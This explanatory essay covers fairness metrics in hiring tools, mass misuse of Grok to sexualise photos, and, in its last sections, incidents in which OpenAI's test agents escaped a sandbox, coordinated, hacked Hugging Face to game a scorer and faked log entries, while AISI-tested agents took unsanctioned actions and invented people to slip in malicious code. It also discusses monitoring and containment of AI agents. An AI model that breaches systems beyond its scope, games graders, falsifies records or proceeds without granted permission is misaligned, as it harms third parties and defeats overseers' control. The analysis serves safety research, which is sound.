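Defenders of the narrow scope can also argue that testing a model for fairness involves a value judgement, because the result depends on which measure of fairness the tester prefers, whereas people rarely dispute whether someone broke into a computer.

The reply has a mathematical basis. Suppose that 60 of the 100 men and 36 of the 100 women were qualified, and that the tool selected 60 men and 36 women but made mistakes. Only 45 of the 60 men and 27 of the 36 women it selected were qualified.

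| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom the tool selects | 60% | 36% |
| Qualified applicants whom the tool selects | 75% | 75% |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 75% | 75% |
| Unqualified applicants whom the tool selects | 37.5% | 14% |

The tool is perfectly fair by the second and third measures, but it fails the four-fifths guideline by the first and, by the last, gives unqualified men a far better chance than unqualified women.

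No amount of engineering would make all four rows equal. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 how the measures depend on one another. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of its qualified members whom the tool selects, and s the share of the selected who are qualified, then

share of the unqualified whom the tool selects = t × q/(1 − q) × (1 − s)/s.

For men this gives 0.75 × 1.5 × 1/3, or 37.5%, and for women 0.75 × 0.5625 × 1/3, or about 14%. If t and s are the same for both groups but q isn't, the result has to differ unless the tool makes no mistakes. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2016. Even a perfect tool would select 60 men and 36 women here. To equalise those numbers at 48, it would have to turn away 12 qualified men and accept 12 unqualified women.

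No experiment can determine which row matters most. A qualified woman who was rejected may care about the second row, and a government that wants to undo past exclusion may care about the first. The figures for who is "qualified" may come from managers who underrated women. So the reply is right that saying only that a model "is unfair" is less definite than saying that someone stole a password.

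But it doesn't apply to an audit that changes only the name, because the two applicants are equally qualified. Such an audit could refute Workday's statement that its technology looks only at qualifications. The auditor would be holding the company to its own statement, as a security researcher does when reporting a jailbreak that breaks the developer's own rule.

Security research on bias also has to choose a measure. Someone must decide what gap(f) measures in the poisoning formula before the attack can begin, and an attack that widens the gap in the first row of the table may not change the gap in the second. If researchers can settle this by stating their measure when there is an attacker, they can also do so without one.

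The reply carries more weight with a government body because the choice of measure is now politically disputed in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths ratio rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law, insofar as they allow liability for unequal effects alone. The attorneys general of fourteen states maintain that such liability remains enforceable, according to the National Law Review. A technical institute that certified hiring tools by the four-fifths ratio would take a side in this dispute. It could avoid that by publishing all four rows of the table and leaving courts and legislators to decide which differences are unlawful.

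## Sexualised images made with Grok: misuse without a break-in

Around the turn of 2026, many people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images. They meant to hurt others, whereas a hiring tool can discriminate without anyone intending harm, but they didn't have to break into anything to do it.

### What the feature allowed

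Grok has an account on Musk's social network X, where it replies publicly to instructions in users' public posts. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button that let users edit any image on the platform without the consent of the person pictured, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*.

The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 image requests and 20,000 images made by Grok from the week beginning on Christmas Day. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people were women. About 2% of all the images showed someone who appeared to be under 18. About 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to someone else's post, so a woman could find an altered picture of herself under her own photograph,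 where her friends and colleagues could see it too.

### How many images?

Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), monitored Grok's account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

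The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, produced the highest estimate, about 3 million sexualised images. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The CCDH extrapolated the total from the 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65%.

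| Estimate | Period | Sexualised images per day |
|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours | About 160,000 |
| New York Times | 9 days | At least 200,000, women only |
| CCDH | 11 days | About 270,000 |

The estimates are fairly close, given that they cover different days and use different definitions. But CCDH didn't look at the requests, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so its total is not a count of victims and mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist.

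CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children. The estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. A sexualised image of a child does not always meet the legal definition of abuse material. But analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material, discovered criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that users of a dark web forum said they had made with Grok (Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026)).

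### How well the restrictions worked

The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that in early January the Grok account admitted to "lapses in safeguards", while Musk said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January X said that only paying users could now edit images, but The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without a subscription still could. Even a working limit would not have protected someone whose harasser had a subscription.

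Five days later X stopped Grok from undressing real people. AI Forensics found that the share of such images on X had dropped below 10% by 13–14 January. The measurement period overlapped with the new restriction, and publicity may have deterred some users, so nobody can say how much of the fall each measure caused. Still, the fall shows that X could have prevented most of the images.

The restrictions on X didn't apply to Grok's own website and app, where AI Forensics and Wired found users could still make far more explicit images. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding sexual images of people who might be minors. Reuters journalists found Grok would make sexualised images of people even after it was told that they had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

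### No safeguard to defeat

A researcher could easily write the threat model that USENIX Security requires. The attackers are users who want a sexualised image of a particular person. The threat surface is the edit button and the public reply. The method works on almost any photograph and takes seconds.

It is much harder to say what these users attacked. The photographs were already public, so nobody stole a secret. The originals were unchanged, and the service kept running. X's terms prohibited sexual content without consent, but most users apparently met no technical barrier enforcing those terms. Some users may have jailbroken Grok, but anyone who simply asked for an image and received it had used the product as it worked at the time. A bug bounty that excludes the content of a model's answers would not have paid for a report of this misuse.

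This gives developers a perverse incentive. Researchers can defeat a weak safeguard and report a flaw, but if a company builds no safeguard, its product has no flaw by the ordinary security definition because there is nothing to defeat. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) argues that Grok's guardrails were not missing by accident. She cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

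### The pictured person as the party to protect

Security researchers usually protect the owner of a system, but the same method can be used to protect someone else. Suppose a woman posts a holiday photograph on X. The asset to protect is her control over intimate images of herself. The attacker is a stranger who has an account and her photograph, can make as many requests as he likes, and can publish the results. She can't change Grok's settings or see his requests. The defence fails if he gets an intimate image of her that she didn't agree to, even if the company allowed it.

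Researchers can now test how well the system protects her. To measure refusal rates, they could photograph consenting adult volunteers and request sexualised versions from accounts that don't belong to the volunteers. If Grok refuses all 300 requests, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time. A 1% failure rate may still be too high for X. If people kept making the requests that produced CCDH's figure of 270,000 images a day, a 99% refusal rate would still let through 2,700 a day. Researchers would also have to count refusals of harmless requests, because a system that refused to edit any picture of a person would get a perfect score.

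For images that get through, they can measure the time to removal. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, has a similar arrangement with X for hate and terrorist content. In May 2026 X committed to reviewing users' reports within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% within 48 hours. In October Ofcom announced that X had met those targets but said it was still concerned about how effectively X took down illegal posts. For the woman in the photograph, the time should be measured until the image is removed, because a platform can review a report quickly and still leave the post up.

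Repeat offences are also measurable. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group, analysed data from 7 January and found that prolific posters accounted for a substantial share of the abuse. CIR's *Grok'd* gives full or partial locations for 20 of the accounts that offended most often. X could publish how many accounts make another such image after having the first removed, though a banned user may return under a new name.

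Choosing a different party to protect also brings the fake job offers in the earlier example into security research, if the researcher protects the people who receive them. The biased hiring assistant stays outside, because it has no attacker whichever party the researcher protects. The change therefore brings in misuse but still leaves out most discrimination.

### Is safety a property of the model?

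In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers can't make a model safe by working on the model alone, because whether an output does harm depends on its context. For example, a marketer and a fraudster may send the same request for a persuasive email, and the model has no way to distinguish them. Refusing the request would fail the marketer, but fulfilling it may help the fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things, and conclude that most defences belong elsewhere, such as in filters that check incoming email.

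Much of the Grok episode fits this argument. An adult may want a picture of herself in a bikini, and a stranger may want an identical picture to humiliate her. The model can't determine whether she agreed, but X knows who posted the photograph and who asked for the change, and it decides whether the result appears under her post.

A developer can still remove a capability without knowing the context. No context makes a sexual image of a child acceptable, so blocking all of them loses nothing of value. Restrictions on images of adults do block some acceptable uses. After talks with Ofcom, xAI (now SpaceXAI) restricted the standalone Grok so that users couldn't make images of real people in revealing clothes, which also prevents an adult from making one of herself. That loss is small compared with the harm the restriction prevents. The fraud example is harder because a model that can't write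 persuasive emails is much less useful.

Grok on X and Grok on its own website were the same chatbot, yet users could do much more harm in one place than in the other, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But Musk's companies controlled both. If safety depends on the whole product, its developer is responsible for more than the model's training. Their argument is stronger for image models that people can download, because users can remove the safeguards, leaving only defences outside the model.

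### The British and EU investigations

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is examining whether X assessed the risks before changing its service, took appropriate steps against illegal images and removed them quickly (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

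Ofcom's powers depend heavily on where an image appears. According to Ofcom (2026), the Online Safety Act generally covers chatbot-made images only if users can share them with one another on the service, or if they are pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, but not the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok, which produced the worst ones. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a broader investigation on 3 February into how the companies developed and deployed Grok, including whether they had safeguards against harmful images made from personal data.

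In October Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had broken the law. It had not yet reached a provisional decision. The investigation had already led X to close a gap that let unverified accounts see pornography.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One report described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as low risk. The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026. By then the Commission had fined only three companies under the Act, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. X was one of them, but its €120 million fine was not over Grok.

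### The EU ban

The EU also changed the law. Michael McNamara, one of the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the change, told Euronews (2026) that people had perceived a gap in how the law dealt with deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

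The law firm William Fry explains that a system doesn't break the ban just because it can make such images. A provider breaks it in either of two cases:

- making such images is the system's intended purpose
- the system's design makes them a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards

The recitals, which explain the law's aims, give examples of safeguards inside the model, such as training it to refuse, and outside it, such as filters and a way to report images (William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026)). The ban therefore combines Narayanan and Kapoor's view with the reply to it. It also removes the perverse incentive, because a developer with no safeguards is now in the weakest legal position. The wording does not specify how often a system must produce such an image before the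 outcome counts as reproducible.

The ban may miss many of the images made with Grok in January, because it covers images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and many of those images showed people in underwear or swimwear. The Commission's draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, could clarify this, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, Lejla Eva Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had welcomed the planned ban but warned that it must not prohibit legitimate uses.

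Enforcement is uncertain too. National authorities share responsibility for it with the EU's AI Office, and 81 members of the European Parliament complained in November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper enforcement framework (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)). Vergnolle doubts whether new rules are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce the old ones vigorously.

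### Images of children and images of adults

In Britain, the AI Security Institute's criminal misuse team works with the Home Office on AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office have mostly handled comparable images of adults. The government gave the images of children only as an example of the team's work, so the team could also take on images of adults, but a security body has reasons to start with children.

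In Britain it is a crime even to possess a sexual image of a child, whether or not AI made it. It was also already a crime to share an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to threaten to. But creating or requesting such an image became illegal only on 6 February 2026, a month after the worst of the Grok episode.

Consent also makes images of adults harder to judge. An investigator can usually tell from the picture alone that a sexual image of a child is illegal, though a teenager's age may be unclear. With an adult, the investigator has to find out whether the person agreed. A body that tests models before release can treat any sexual image of a child as a failure, but it would need a rule about consent to score images of adults.

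These reasons support starting with children more than they support covering only children. Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent is now also a crime in Britain, and Ofcom already puts such images in the same "priority" category of illegal content as child abuse material. Images of adults are also easier to test for, because researchers can recruit adult volunteers, whereas a tester who made a sexual image of a child could be committing a crime.

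## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: when the AI system is the attacker

The people who misused Grok meant harm but did not break into any computers. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well they could attack software.

### The break-in

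OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox without internet access. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says its agents reached the internet on 8 July through an internal service that supplied them with software. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and several software flaws to get deep into Hugging Face's systems, where they read private data and copied four private code repositories.

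OpenAI invited three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

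### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers online. Wijk and colleagues think most of them were instead trying to find out how to fool a scorer. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret code for any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and took it to mean that a scorer would check how they had obtained the code. They hoped files at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the code they already had.

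The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% seemed to be looking mainly for information about the scorer, and about 30% for solutions or records of earlier attempts. These figures are rough because Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the motives and had little time to check the results. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

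Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server". A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered the email manipulative. But these doubts rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents sent an alert.

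### Two months of warnings

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents in shared storage, and others soon do the same |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to ExploitGym, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After a service fails, staff discover that agents had taken administrator control of it |
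| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a separate alert and finds that its agents were probably responsible |

While investigating that last alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. The software developer Simon Willison calls this exchange his favourite detail (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

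Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Security practitioners at IANS, an advisory firm, also saw serious gaps in monitoring and governance (*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, 2026). OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

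### Intent or behaviour?

The test of direction classes this incident differently depending on whose system one is asking about. It was a security matter for Hugging Face, because it was an ordinary intrusion by an outsider, and a safety matter for OpenAI, because its own AI system did harm to the world.

The attack seems to fall under safety by the test of intent, because nobody at OpenAI wanted it and OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent. Lin and colleagues also place misaligned objectives under safety.

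"Intent" can mean wanting to do harm or doing something on purpose. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to gain access to a computer on purpose, knowing that one has no permission, whatever the motive. An agent that writes that a system is out of scope and then enters it comes close to this second kind of intent. Security staff can't settle during a break-in whether such text shows that a model knows anything in the sense that a person does.

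The question does not arise if an attack is defined by behaviour, as any unauthorised act that damages a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The agents damaged all three when they read secrets, altered private code at Hugging Face and overloaded a service at OpenAI until it failed. Hugging Face could apply this definition on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible.

Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because it also covers a faulty backup program that makes a server unavailable by flooding it with requests. The agents differ from that program in how they respond to a defence, just as Eve differs from noise on the line. The program would keep making the same mistake, but when OpenAI blocked the agents' earlier route in early July, they found another within days. A defender has to plan for the worst case against an opponent like that, whether or not it has intentions.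 Researchers can test for this behaviour by blocking one route in a sealed environment and recording whether the agent looks for another.

OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that such behaviour does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

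### The model as an untrusted employee

OpenAI's changes since July largely follow Shah and colleagues' proposal to treat a suspect model like an untrusted employee:

- It is cutting research systems' access to the internet, and puts two independent layers of network controls around high-risk work.
- It runs untrusted code in isolated virtual machines.
- It is building tools that use its own models to attack its research systems and find weaknesses.
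- It has extended automated monitoring of models' actions and written reasoning to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30.

It also stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

Engineers can adopt and test these measures without knowing why a model misbehaves. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert helps only if staff act on it, and in June they let the test continue.

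Companies often guard against a dishonest employee by requiring a colleague's approval, which works because the colleague is unlikely to be dishonest in the same way. This safeguard may not work for AI agents that are copies of one model, because they may all be dishonest in the same way. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

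Logs are also less reliable if the employee can rewrite them. The agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained some faked entries. The faked entries they found were all small experiments. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, so the two teams may have been describing different records. Either way, a developer needs to keep a record that its agents can't access.

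The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were too long for people to read. They could not rule out that the model had misled them about the attack, in which copies of it had taken part.

### What training had rewarded

Treating a model as an untrusted employee doesn't explain why it broke the rules. OpenAI looked for the cause in the research model's training, which rewards a model for completing tasks and makes it more likely to repeat whatever behavior led to the reward.

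In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and earned a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common as before, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data the agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

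OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In ExploitGym, the model then faced tasks that it probably couldn't complete honestly. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 have not been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly correlational. A stronger test would train a second copy of the model without the mistaken rewards, give it the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment, and see whether it attacked anything. OpenAI's report doesn't describe such an experiment. Outsiders couldn't run one, because the effect of training was outside the scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI, and they had no access to the research model. OpenAI had encrypted the model and withdrawn it from its own researchers too, which is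 a sensible way to secure a dangerous model but makes the cause of its behavior harder to study.

METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

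### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose remit includes risks from the models themselves, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber test with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

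In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, stopped the tests within an hour and found no evidence of real harm.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the task, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

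The runs don't give a reliable rate of misbehaviour for either model. They were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI also can't say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

According to OpenAI, AISI counted GPT-5.6 Sol's actions as unsanctioned because they involved real outside services and the task didn't require them. This standard depends on behaviour, so testers can apply it without inferring the model's intent, but they do have to decide where the task ends. They should make that boundary clear to the agent beforehand, or a violation may show only that the instructions were incomplete.

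### Does containment deal with the cause?

One reading of these incidents is that security methods now apply to the central problem of AI safety, which is how to keep control of a system that acts against its developer's wishes. Researchers long had to discuss this problem mostly through thought experiments, but they now have logs of real attacks and can measure how well a sandbox or monitor works against agents that try to get around it. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

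On the other reading, these methods detect the behaviour but don't remove its cause. OpenAI's repairs in early July fixed a flaw in a service but did not change the agents. Some of those agents had been trained while the earlier message board and route to the internet were open, and had learned to look for both. More capable models will probably find flaws that their developers have missed.

Monitoring may also become less informative. Much of it relies on models writing down what they plan to do, but if developers punish a model for what it writes, it may learn to omit its plan and still carry it out. OpenAI says developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading what models write.

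Developers can sometimes change the behaviour without fully understanding it. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. Even a low rate can still matter when many agents are running. If one agent in 20 had attacked before, a 100-fold drop would leave one in 2,000, or about ten attackers in a test with 20,000 agents. In July, one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

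The evidence so far better supports the second reading. When a sandbox contains a model, that shows the sandbox works, but the same model may still attack other systems when it runs somewhere less secure. Security tests can still help developers check whether they have corrected the cause, because developers can give a retrained model the same opportunities to attack and count how often it does.

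The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, are mixed. OpenAI changed the training data and how it graded the model during training. It reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

AISI's simulations suggest the opposite for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then continued without receiving it.

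These attacks took place only in simulations, so they don't show how often Astra would attack in ordinary use. The difference between the models may reflect skill as well as willingness, because a more capable model can spot more chances to attack. Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday coding and worse when an attack could help it finish a difficult task.
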